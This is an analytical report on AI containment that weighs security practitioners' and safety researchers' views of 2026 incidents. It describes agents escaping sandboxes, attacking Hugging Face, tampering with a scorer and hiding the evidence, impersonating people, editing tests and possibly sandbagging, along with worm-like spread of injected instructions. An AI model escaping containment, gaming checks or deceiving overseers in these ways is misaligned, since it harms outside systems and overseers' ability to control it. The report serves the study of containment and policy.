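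These precautions seem useful against systems near human level. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted guards to contain a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game", because the systems might find superhuman ways to cooperate as well as to escape. They could, for example, arrive at the same plan without exchanging a message.

OpenAI's agents recruited one another on their message board, which is a reason for caution about using AI models as guards even at present levels of ability. The agents had a shared task and had not been asked to guard anything, so the incident doesn't show how models assigned as guards would behave. But it suggests that a guard should be a different model from the one it guards and share no services with it.

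*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes aligning several superintelligences together, each in its own box. It does not specify how to build the boxes, and it acknowledges that using more of them increases the risk that at least one system escapes, just as running more tests does.

Carlsmith prefers a gradual approach in which people check the work of systems they can still understand, then use those systems to help check slightly stronger ones, and so on. This avoids relying on a superintelligence to guard an equally capable one from the start. But each generation has to be trustworthy before it helps check the next, so the plan depends on alignment as well as containment.

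### Three ranges of ability

Authors disagree much less about weak systems than about strong ones. Some don't address every capability range directly, so some entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| | Below expert level | Around expert level | Far above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | A box can hold, but good behaviour in it proves little | Any safety is temporary | The system gets out |
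| Carlsmith | People can foresee or detect most plans | Restricting options is most valuable here | Needs trusted superhuman help and control of motives |
| Vermeer and Heitzenrater | Ordinary security engineering applies | Add protections as the attacker improves | Safeguards might still block, delay or expose an attack |
| Turchin | Very many uses are acceptable | Many independent measures, few uses | Too dangerous to run even once |

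The strategic argument is weak for a system below expert level. Its keepers know more than it does about how it could escape, and they can usually work out what it is doing. Simple mistakes can still cause harm, but a developer can correct them without having to outwit the system.

When a system is around expert level, the outcome depends on the handicap and on how quickly people respond. The leading systems of 2026 are in this range for containment purposes, though their abilities are uneven. They can find software flaws that the software's developers missed, yet they have left plain records of their plans. Developers should therefore set a system's restrictions according to its strongest relevant skill, not its average, because a system with ordinary social skills could still be far better than its keepers at finding a way out of a virtual machine.

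Nobody has direct evidence about whether containment would hold a system far above expert level. The pessimists have the better argument about ordinary software sandboxes, because keepers would have to find every serious flaw before a system much better at finding flaws did. The RAND hypothesis is more plausible for a system with very few connections and safeguards based on physical or mathematical limits, but such a system would also be much less useful. Under both Carlsmith's and Turchin's plans, developers would first do as much as possible with weaker systems.

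Developers would need to know when a system is about to leave the middle range of capability. They would normally find out by testing it, but a system that deliberately underperformed on the tests could cross the threshold unnoticed.

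## Were the 2026 failures only bad security practice?

Many security practitioners blamed the 2026 incidents on developers skipping precautions that the security industry has recommended for decades. They saw no need for a theory about superhuman strategies and thought the incidents showed more about how companies run tests than about AI. Some of the people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face disagree, because they expect later agents to get past better precautions too.

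### The charge that developers skipped the basics

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, made one of the bluntest versions of the charge on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Willison quotes him as saying that an open-weight model from 2025, published for anyone to run, could have managed this kind of escape and then hacked into most networks if it had a "pentest harness". This is software that equips a model to carry out the sort of attack that companies commission to test their own defences. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," Ptacek added.

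In October the security publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen cybersecurity professionals, who mostly agreed. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI system, summarises their view as blaming a failure to use containment practices that were in textbooks by the 1990s. It quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, who blamed the Hugging Face attack on a hole that was "not configured correctly". Dan Wallach of RAND complained that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". According to the post, the interviewees thought AI companies reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades because the companies treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, where they consider themselves the experts.

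Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quotes another practitioner, Antani, who said "fear-mongering" by the leading AI companies was causing a "collective eye roll" among people who knew the subject. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) likewise blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments.

Johnson (2026) reports a milder view in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. The experts in the article accept that language models present real risks, but think people can test and largely control them with familiar security measures and policy choices. Someone can hold this view without thinking the incidents were trivial.

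### What the record supports

Matthew Green, the cryptographer whose warning about shared package caches appeared earlier, assesses other people's arguments about the incidents in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) and accepts much of the practitioners' argument. Installing published security fixes is among the most basic security practices, but Green points out that OpenAI, besides ignoring the warning in May, rebuilt the package server in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

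The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also agree with this part of the criticism. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The simple remedies described earlier would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI as well.

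Lee's account of the Hugging Face attack is incomplete, though. The agents reached the internet through what Green calls a chain of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A configuration check would not have found them. Practitioners can fairly reply that good security design assumes such flaws exist and puts a second barrier behind the first. So the agents needed real skill to get past the first barrier, and OpenAI's poor practice made it much easier for them to go further.

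Wallach's complaint is accurate about OpenAI's handling of the break-in, which the company did not connect to its own agents until about a week after the worst of it. It doesn't fit the earlier breakout, which OpenAI staff noticed and allowed to continue. Better detection software won't help if nobody acts on what it finds.

Ptacek presented the claim about 2025 models as a belief, but an experiment could test it. OpenAI could rebuild the July environment with the same flaws and put a 2025 open-weight model inside. If the model failed, that would be evidence against Ptacek's claim. If it succeeded, the frontier companies would look more careless, but the result would also suggest that the world is more dangerous, because anyone can run an open-weight model and it can't be withdrawn after release.

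Ptacek's claim is also only about ability. Somebody who builds a pentest harness has already decided that the model should attack a network, whereas OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face as a target themselves. Even if a weaker model could have carried out the attack, his remark leaves open whether it would have been as inclined to start it.

The number of organisations involved makes it harder to blame the failures on carelessness alone. Hermes lists two companies beyond those already described. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three outside systems in May by guessing logins or reusing credentials left in public. In October the French developer Mistral said that its new model had tried to operate beyond its test environment before staff cut it off. Wallach reasonably treats Mistral as the good example, since the company was watching and reacted, but the case also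 shows that an agent may try to leave a test environment even when staff are monitoring it.

Security specialists have had the same experience. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, told Axios about a hacking exercise in which an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the answer might be on the system behind it. Peña said the company "had to learn" how to add guardrails, context and rules of engagement, and how to stop the agent from constantly hunting for answers. Armadin is run by experienced attackers and still had to learn this, so the textbooks of the 1990s did not contain everything a developer needs.

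### The case that better barriers will not be enough

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can harden their sandboxes, but in six months their agents will be much more capable. If those agents are as motivated as the ones in July, they will search just as hard for holes.

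Cotra was surprised by how much effort the July agents put into the automatic scorer. She compared them to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and replace the surveillance footage that could expose them. She wants developers, researchers and governments to work out how to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards.

A simple model shows when hardening becomes a losing battle. Suppose a sandbox has 20 serious flaws. The developer has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and the agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the agent finds at least one flaw that the developer missed with probability

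1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. The next table shows what happens as the agent improves.

| Agent's chance of finding each flaw | Chance of escape if the developer fixes 90% of flaws | Share the developer must fix to keep the chance at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 50% | 64% | 99.8% |

If developers don't improve their security, they soon fall behind their agents. But they can use the same models to look for flaws first, remove features so there are fewer flaws to find, and add a second barrier. Whether containment can keep working therefore depends on how fast developers improve relative to their agents, which nobody has measured well.

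Security practitioners disagree about whether sandboxes can be trusted, and some share Cotra's doubts about current barriers. In the virtual-machine test described earlier, Trail of Bits reported that the model still escaped after the tester installed every available update and then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code. Schneier, a well-known security writer, said of containing an agent this way, "It won't work".

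The two sides often talk past each other because they are answering different questions.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Practitioners who blame the basics | Their critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the July attack need an advanced model? | Factual | No; Ptacek thinks a 2025 model would have been enough | OpenAI at first spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted by Hermes |
| Will good sandboxes hold later agents? | About future models | Largely, if developers apply known controls | Not for long, in Cotra's view, if the agents still want to get out |
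| Who has to act? | About responsibility | The companies, by following established practice | Companies and governments, through rules that bind everyone |

Evidence from 2026 bears mostly on the first question. A practitioner can be right that a patch would have stopped the July attack but wrong about attacks in 2028. Even if Cotra's forecast proves correct, that would not excuse OpenAI for leaving a kernel unpatched.

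### Green's worm

Green's essay raises a problem that would remain even if every sandbox were perfect. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Green argues that the July incident produced "the two halves of a worm": a message that changes what an agent does, and an agent that passes such messages on.

Some of OpenAI's agents followed a note they found in the shared package cache and then left their own notes there. Personal agents could spread a harmful instruction in the same way by email or chat. This can happen without any agent escaping its sandbox, because a sandbox protects the computer it runs on but doesn't control what the agent reads.

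Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent contacts and how many of those obey. If every affected agent sends the message to 30 others and 2% of them follow it and pass it on, each one affects 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. If 5% obey, each affects 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round alone reaches about 58 agents. Halving the contacts to 15 would lower that average to 0.75 and end the outbreak. Limiting how many messages an agent may send can therefore stop an instruction from spreading through a population of agents, even though it does little to protect an individual agent.

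The best-defended agents are probably some way below that threshold. Anthropic reported that single prompt injections succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, each infected agent would have to reach about 1,000 others for a worm to keep spreading. But many people run agents with weaker defenses, and a worm's author could improve the odds by trying many versions.

The July agents are also an imperfect model for personal assistants. They worked on similar tasks and had reason to find one another's notes useful. An assistant that books someone's flights has no such reason to follow a stranger's message, so a worm would have to trick it. Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but adds that nobody has seen such an attack outside a laboratory.

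*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) made a similar forecast in March, well before OpenAI's disclosures. Its evidence was an attack on Cline, a programming tool. Someone altered Cline so that it also installed an AI agent with full access to the user's machine, and the agent reached about 4,000 machines before anyone noticed. Lemmer-Webber acknowledged that this wasn't a worm, because a person had started the attack and the installed agents did not spread it. But the attack does show that someone could place thousands of agents on other people's computers, which a worm would otherwise have to do itself.

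Green also stresses that incidents continued, citing the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. OpenAI had every reason to get its filtering of outbound traffic right by then, and it still missed a gap. Practitioners can read this as more poor practice, since such filtering is an old technique. But after enough such failures, an explanation also has to cover why capable organisations find the basics so hard to do.

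### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In an essay on the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan describe two communities that interpret them in opposite ways. AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis for alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions, and don't think AI has reached a new milestone in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan think both communities are partly right and that the polarisation is doing harm.

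They agree with the practitioners that the incidents are primarily a security problem. They reject the assumption that a "rogue" agent is catastrophic in itself because it could go on to do countless things, and would rather identify each specific risk and defend against it. They put cyberattacks first, because an agent can carry one out by itself, and also want defences against biological and military risks.

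This approach gives people something definite to build, but it depends on having the right list. In July, AISI's agents invented identities and tried to pressure a software maintainer, which AISI had not seen before in that form. A defence designed only around technical hacking would have missed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the practitioners about whether the problem is solved. They call the security of AI agents "AI control", a term that largely overlaps with containment, and deny that it consists of applying 30-year-old methods to a new subject. Known methods were enough for July's agents, but Kapoor and Narayanan think that as agents improve, people will be able to control them only by investing enough in new methods. They are cautiously optimistic that such investment can keep pace.

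They want investment of three kinds:

- research into better ways of controlling more capable agents;
- work that turns existing research and known techniques into tools that people can easily use;
- changes within companies to make sure staff adopt those tools.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is an example of the third. A company rule to end the run at any sign of agents communicating across sandboxes might have changed that decision, but research into stronger sandboxes would not have.

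### Views they changed

The essay revises the same two authors' *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In that earlier essay, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but people still regard as normal technologies. They argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

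They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also focused on the risks of widely deployed AI and paid too little attention to the risks during development and testing, when the 2026 incidents happened. Finally, they underestimated how uneven AI progress is, and therefore how quickly models could improve in a particular field such as hacking.

The first admission matters most for containment. The 2025 argument relied on companies acting sensibly in their own interest, and in 2026 some of the best-funded companies in the industry did not. Containment can hardly be called easy in practice if the organisations with the most money and expertise keep failing at it, even when each failure has a simple technical fix.

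Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that other parts of their view have held up, including their "continuity hypothesis", which they think the incidents support. The agents' behaviour came to light and caused a public outcry while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, so society had a warning it could act on.

The July agents wrote openly about their plans, but Anthropic's January incident took months to come to light, and newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. The hypothesis that the failures were only bad security practice will be less comforting if agents become better at concealment before they become dangerous.

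### Willison's advice

Willison's recommendations fit the second item on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, which is turning known techniques into usable tools. Most programmers who run agents don't have a security team or the patience to build a sandbox from scratch. In November 2026 Willison and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers for these programmers. The servers use what he calls the external sandbox pattern, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and executes its code inside it, as in Claude Cowork.

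The three servers accept the same commands, so a user can switch between them and connect any of several popular programming agents. They include two controls described earlier: a proxy that keeps the user's keys from the agent, and a list of approved sites that the user can change while the sandbox is running.

This protects against the problems an ordinary programmer is most likely to face, such as a mistaken command or a malicious instruction in a downloaded file. Willison says his aim is to make it safer to try out models on one's own machine. A tool that does this well may not contain a frontier model that spends hours looking for unknown flaws.

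Lists of approved sites also need care. Willison describes how the security firm Parameter Labs found a way to take over ChatGPT users' accounts from inside a sandboxed preview. The preview could load programs only from a handful of approved sites, but one of them, a large video site, would pass on an attacker's code. OpenAI fixed the flaw. The attack did not require an AI agent to outwit anyone. Experienced engineers had used a standard control, but an approved site could do more than they expected, much as in Claude Cowork.

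Willison's main advice to AI companies is to closely monitor their test environments. After Anthropic's disclosure, he called tests of a model's hacking ability "a spectacularly risky business". Monitoring is older and less exciting than a new kind of sandbox, and at OpenAI it would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the test.

### Containment or alignment at the margin

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. Their evidence is that companies had neglected control even though effective techniques were available.

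The chance that an agent does harm outside its sandbox is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 2% of runs include an attempt and 10% of attempts succeed, harm occurs in 0.2% of runs. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, and better containment makes them less likely to succeed. Halving either probability halves the risk, so additional money should go to whichever is cheaper to halve.

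In 2026, improving containment was probably easier than making models cheat less. Patching a kernel or giving each agent its own login takes days, whereas nobody knows how to halve the rate at which models cheat on hard tasks without causing side effects. But this advantage will shrink once companies have made the easy repairs. If agents improve while the sandbox stays the same, the 10% will rise even though nobody has done anything wrong, which is the situation Cotra expects.

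*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a claim about where additional spending does the most good is compatible with thinking that control alone will eventually fail. Kapoor and Narayanan say that alignment alone is not enough, which few people in AI safety would deny.

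They disagree more about time scales. Someone who expects AI systems to become far more capable than the people containing them within a few years has reason to fund alignment now, because the research may take that long, while someone who expects slower, more continuous progress can spend on containment first and adjust later. The 2026 incidents can't settle this disagreement, because they all involved agents that people could still understand and stop.

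### Liability

Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Liability is attractive because it makes a developer pay for damage whose cost would otherwise fall on strangers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that better containment costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million loss to outsiders from 10% to 2%. It saves outsiders an average of $1.6 million a year, which is more than it costs. A developer with no liability would pay the $1 million and get none of the savings, while a fully liable developer would save a net $600,000 a year on average.

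The incentive weakens if victims don't know who harmed them. If they can trace only half of the incidents, the precaution saves the developer $800,000 in expected claims and no longer pays for itself. This is a practical worry, since the first two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion. Liability would therefore work better if developers also had to keep records and tell the people affected.

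The dispute over the basics also affects what kind of liability would work. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the practitioners are right, that should be fairly easy to show, because the missing precautions were well known. But if Cotra is right about later agents, a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still lose control. The victim would then bear the loss, unless the law made developers pay regardless of fault. "Liable for what their agents do" suggests this stricter rule, under which it would matter much less whether OpenAI was careless.

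Courts would still have to divide the blame in some cases, such as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the application that a Modal customer had left open, and the victims with weak passwords. Liability is also a poor remedy for a disaster, because the company pays only after the damage is done, and only as much as it can afford.

So far, US agencies have relied on voluntary guidance for such incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, published ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting these incidents. Liability could give companies a financial reason to follow such guidance, and a court might use the practices to decide what counts as reasonable care.

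Kapoor and Narayanan also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to curb the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Cotra goes further in asking for rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly". She recognises that a company that pauses its tests alone may lose ground to rivals. Liability also applies to every company, but it lets each one decide how much risk is worth paying for.

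### The word "rogue"

Some writers object to the word "rogue" because it hides these questions of responsibility. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines but likely to obscure important issues. Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) argues more broadly that the metaphors people use for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy, and finds this fault in both alarm about rogue minds and utopian hype. The security researcher Salvatore Stolfo, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, says that none of the models went rogue, because they were pursuing the goals people had assigned them.

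Stolfo's point fairly corrects the image of a machine rebelling, but it covers very different kinds of behaviour. As Infosecurity Magazine notes, Anthropic's model mistook real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents appear to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Both were pursuing an assigned goal, but accurate instructions might have stopped Anthropic's model and probably would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

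People can reject the word "rogue" and still take the danger seriously. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, adds in the subtitle that they still pose risks, and Moody reports growing concern among researchers and their calls for a slowdown. In one of Moody's examples, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. A headline about rogue agents would draw readers' attention to the strange impersonation and away from the company's silence.

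## How do one-line dismissals compare with longer analyses?

Much of the public argument about containment is made in single sentences. Some people dismiss the danger with "just unplug it" or "just keep it off the internet." Others dismiss containment with "a smarter system will always get out" or "partial measures give false security." Both groups tend to leave out a premise their conclusion needs. The premises listed below are reconstructions, since none of the speakers set out an argument in this form.

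### Dismissing the danger

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson provided an example of "just unplug it" at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. He recalled saying in public that he had nothing to fear from an unruly AI, because "I just unplug it". As an argument, this becomes:

1. If an AI system becomes dangerous, somebody will notice while a switch still works.
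2. That person will be willing and able to use the switch.
3. Cutting the power will stop every copy of the system.
4. So a dangerous AI is nothing to fear.

The argument relies most on the unstated assumption that someone will notice in time. Yudkowsky disputed this in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast interview. He suggested that Tyson imagine being inside the box, and smarter than the person outside who is pointing a gun at it. Anyone in that position would avoid making threats, so the person outside might see nothing unruly until it was too late.

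The 2026 incidents count at least as heavily against the second premise. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the attack on Hugging Face for several days, but that some of them left the tests running even though they had known since May that agents were reaching the internet. In September, staff tried to stop a run promptly, but it took them two and a half hours. In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky described experiments in which smoke seeped into a room where three people were sitting. Someone reacted only about a third of the time, because each person saw the others looking calm. People who say "just unplug it" treat noticing a danger and acting on it as one step, but they are separate.

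Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer reply in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the most powerful models run in company data centres and earn money, so their owners are reluctant to switch them off. They also say that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. This was a fair account of the warning signs before 2026, but OpenAI's pause after the September incident shows that companies will sometimes switch models off, though its July shutdown took ten days.

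Sam Harris, who conducted the interview, put the case for keeping AI offline: "we're not going to be so stupid as to release this onto the Internet". He was describing a common intuition and said he wasn't sure it was true. The argument is:

1. A contained AI can do serious harm only through an outside connection.
2. Developers can run it with no such connection, even an indirect one.
3. They will keep doing so when a connection would make the system more useful.
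4. So the system is safe.

The third premise matters most here. At a later debate, in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), a panellist recalled that people used to say nobody would be dumb enough to put such an AI online. The transcript attributes this remark to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but the speaker was evidently Soares. By the time of that debate, developers routinely gave agents internet access. In 2018 Yudkowsky had worried that developers would feel they had to run AI on commercial cloud services, with the latest software updates, to stay competitive.

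OpenAI's July sandbox shows why the second premise can also mislead. Perrigo calls it "offline", but although it had no direct internet connection, its package server could reach the internet. People were wrong to treat "keep it off the internet" as a prediction of what developers would do, but it remains good advice. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports security experts' view that air-gapped testing may now be essential for the models most capable of hacking.

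### Dismissing containment

In the same closing remarks in 2018, Tyson described changing his mind after hearing about the podcast guest's reply to him. He now accepted that "The A.I. gets out of the box every time." That argument is:

1. The AI is more intelligent than its keepers.
2. It can therefore think of ways out that they can't.
3. At least one of those ways will always work.
4. So it will always get out.

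Tyson compared an AI's human keepers to chimpanzees who agree not to enter a dangerous room, then go in when a human throws a banana inside. The comparison supports the conclusion only if the AI's lead over its keepers is as wide as ours over chimpanzees. The unstated premise is that any AI more capable than us is as capable as an AI can be. A system slightly better than its keepers at finding software flaws may still fail to find one in time.

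Yudkowsky argued more carefully in the interview. He said a box would not save people from something "significantly smarter" than they are, because they can't foresee everything it might try. He allowed that a person can work out every possibility in a game as small as noughts and crosses, but not in a complicated system that nobody fully understands. Someone in the Middle Ages who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they wouldn't know. Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain is such a system, and that a superintelligence could therefore find ways to influence people that they wouldn't understand even if it explained them beforehand.

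He illustrated this with his two role-play wins of 2002. Tyson's "every time" does not fit the later games, two of which Yudkowsky lost.

Sceptics of AI risk sometimes argue the opposite from the same premise. They say an AI is either all-powerful, in which case no design can restrain it, or an ordinary machine with an off switch. This leaves out the systems between these extremes, which were the ones involved in all of the 2026 incidents.

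Yudkowsky also came close to the dismissal of partial measures. Harris had suggested that people would fight bad AI with good AI, piece by piece, as they already fight malicious software. "It doesn't scale," Yudkowsky replied. He saw no continuity between stopping small pieces of hostile code and stopping something smarter than its opponents. To conclude that partial measures give false security, somebody would have to add two more premises:

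1. A partial measure will fail against a capable enough system.
2. People who rely on it will take risks they would otherwise have avoided.
3. Those extra risks will outweigh the harm that the measure prevents.
4. So the measure leaves people worse off than having none.

There is some evidence for the second premise. Anthropic now gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier, partly because its containment has improved. But the conclusion depends on the third premise, which is quantitative. Suppose a sandbox stops 80% of the escapes that would otherwise happen. The developer would have to run more than five times as many equally risky tests for the sandbox to result in more escapes. If the sandbox stopped only half, more than twice as many tests would be enough. Against a system that no sandbox could hold, any extra risk-taking would make matters worse. The dismissal may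 therefore be right about a superintelligence but wrong about the agents of 2026.

### Five points of comparison

Longer arguments have more room to state their assumptions. This report discussed three of them in detail earlier: the impossibility paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, Turchin's nuclear-plant model, and Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on the 2026 incidents. Two forum posts are also useful for comparison.

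*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, from 2014, imagined a large government project building the first AGI before anyone could guarantee its safety. Its author argued that ordinary computer security could contain the early systems as long as they could not yet improve themselves rapidly. People would approve all incoming data, and a failsafe would freeze the system if its code changed too much too fast. The author expected the first AGI to resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than the first atomic bomb.

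*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) answers the claim that anyone can turn a computer off. In its scenario, an AI secretly takes control of the leading AI companies and supplies them with profitable inventions. Some companies shut the system down because its abilities and opacity alarm them, but they fall behind competitors that keep using it. The AI eventually runs the economy, and by then it can show its overseers false information, as the Stuxnet virus did to technicians at an Iranian nuclear site.

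The entries in the table are judgements, and another reader might fill in some of them differently.

| Argument | Threat model | Range of ability | Evidence | What would prove it wrong | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just unplug it" (Tyson) | An unruly AI | None stated | None | Not stated | Dropped after Tyson heard a counterargument |
| "Keep it offline" (Harris) | An AI that could reach markets and bank records | Possible superintelligence | None | Not stated | Harris already doubted it |
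| "Every time" (Tyson) | A persuasive AI | Anything smarter than its keeper | A report of role-plays | One box that holds | None known |
| "It doesn't scale" (Yudkowsky) | An attacker smarter than people | Above human level | Comparison with anti-virus software | Not stated | None known |
| *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* | An AI that changes its own code or persuades its keepers | Below rapid self-improvement | Engineering history | Asks for counterexamples on one point | Author conceded points in the comments |
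| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | An AI that controls companies and infrastructure | Far above human level | Historical comparisons | Not stated | None known |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Any program that might harm people | All levels | A proof | An error in the proof | Softened the abstract but kept the title |
| Turchin | An AI that turns on its keepers | Several levels, by rough IQ | Comparison with nuclear safety | Not stated | Now doubts that most of the ideas suit current AI |
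| Kapoor and Narayanan | Specific risks, with cyberattacks first | Current agents and gradual improvements on them | The 2026 incidents | Control research failing to keep pace | Admitted several mistakes |

The longer works do better on the threat model, the range of ability and the evidence, but little better at stating what would prove them wrong. They also record more revisions, but this may partly be because people who write at length about a subject are more likely to return to it. Nine hand-picked arguments can't show how short and long arguments compare in general.

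Changing one's mind is also useful only if the new view is better supported. Tyson replaced one unconditional claim with its opposite after learning of an argument, without any new evidence about AI systems. He doesn't seem to have taken either claim entirely seriously, since he followed the second with "Yes, we're all going to die. No."

### Length and precision

A long argument can fail to address the question it was written to answer. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only the prediction of harm, a much narrower subject than their title suggests. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* starts with a hostile AI far more capable than people, and most of the post describes how such an AI could win, so a sceptic who doubts that anyone will build one soon can accept nearly all of it.

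One commenter pointed out in a single sentence that Scott Aaronson, one of the sceptics quoted, had asked how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular would kill everyone. The post instead answered a question about much stronger systems. Models well beyond GPT-5 are now in use, and doubts about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have held up. Another commenter thought the scenario supported controlling robot factories and weapons, because the AI needed them to do damage.

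Short claims can also be easy to test. At the 2026 debate, Soares said the programming agent Claude Code sometimes edits the tests it is supposed to pass. Schmidt replied that users should tell it to do all the steps and "then it'll follow them." A developer could test this by giving an agent the same hard task many times with that instruction. Two months later, METR published a catalogue of agents that knowingly overstepped their instructions, which is evidence against Schmidt's claim as a general rule. But nobody had explicitly told AISI's agents what they must not do, so clearer instructions might still help in some cases.

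Schmidt also said there was plenty of evidence that a superintelligence "can be contained and it can be driven". Nobody can test this yet, because no superintelligence exists, and evidence from weaker systems can't establish it. Ptacek's remark that a 2025 model could have carried out the July escape is just as short, but an experiment could test it.

The claim in a headline is often stronger than the claim in the article. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard to contain*, Olson (2026) urges AI companies to accept uncomfortable trade-offs to make their models more secure. That advice makes sense only if companies can still contain their models by accepting such trade-offs, which someone who read only the headline might not realise.

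### An exchange on LessWrong

In early 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong asked why containment was not the primary strategy for AI safety. The writer argued that an AI with no internet access can harm the world only through people, and that developers can protect those people. They could train staff to resist persuasion, rotate them in shifts, screen out anyone especially vulnerable, and prevent those who talk to the AI from releasing it. The writer therefore saw little relevance in the AI-box role-plays.

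The post also answered the comparison with chess. Because developers set the rules, they can give themselves a king and three rooks and leave the AI with only a king. The writer accepted that companies would resist such restrictions and wanted governments to impose them, as they do on nuclear power plants. Even an AI limited to text and images could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, for example by helping to develop drugs. The writer also thought partial containment would buy time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic.

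This was a much better argument than "just keep it off the internet", because it dealt with persuasion, commercial pressure and the loss of usefulness. Its weakest assumption was that developers could impose the handicap on systems people wanted to use. The agents that escaped in 2026 worked with package servers and other tools, so they were far less restricted than the argument assumed. The argument was also too favourable to containment when comparing it with alignment. Partial containment can be catastrophic if it fails while developers are relying on it, and partial alignment may reduce how often a system tries to escape.

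Turchin replied that most of the nuclear-plant model's ideas were unlikely to work now that many copies of chatbots are running and there are models anyone can download. One that might still work was a "landmine", a secret word or puzzle that would stop the AI, like a jailbreak in reverse.

The original writer agreed with several of the limitations in Turchin's paper and accepted that regulating downloadable models might not be feasible. The writer still preferred containment because a full solution to alignment seemed unlikely before 2030, and asked why a superintelligence in a well-designed box would be so dangerous. The writer thought the box would gain valuable time even in the worst case.

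Turchin answered in two sentences that the only use for a superintelligence was as a weapon against other superintelligences, and that an IQ of 300 would be enough to solve ageing and space exploration. Turchin gave no evidence for the IQ figure, which has no clear meaning for an AI, but did raise a question that the original post had largely passed over, namely whether people need a superintelligence at all. If weaker systems can do everything people want, containment never has to hold a superintelligence, and the case for containment becomes much stronger. Success with weaker systems provides little reassurance, though, if companies build a superintelligence anyway.

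### Online opinion about boxing

Another forum commenter, writing from memory, said that people argued about boxing until Yudkowsky won two role-plays, and then mostly stopped discussing it. According to the commenter, nobody pressed AI companies to box their systems, and the companies felt free to run experiments such as WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that could browse the web. The commenter thought the community was too dismissive of partial solutions, and that with more support for boxing, people might have demanded that such models always run in virtual machines and make only requests that read web pages.

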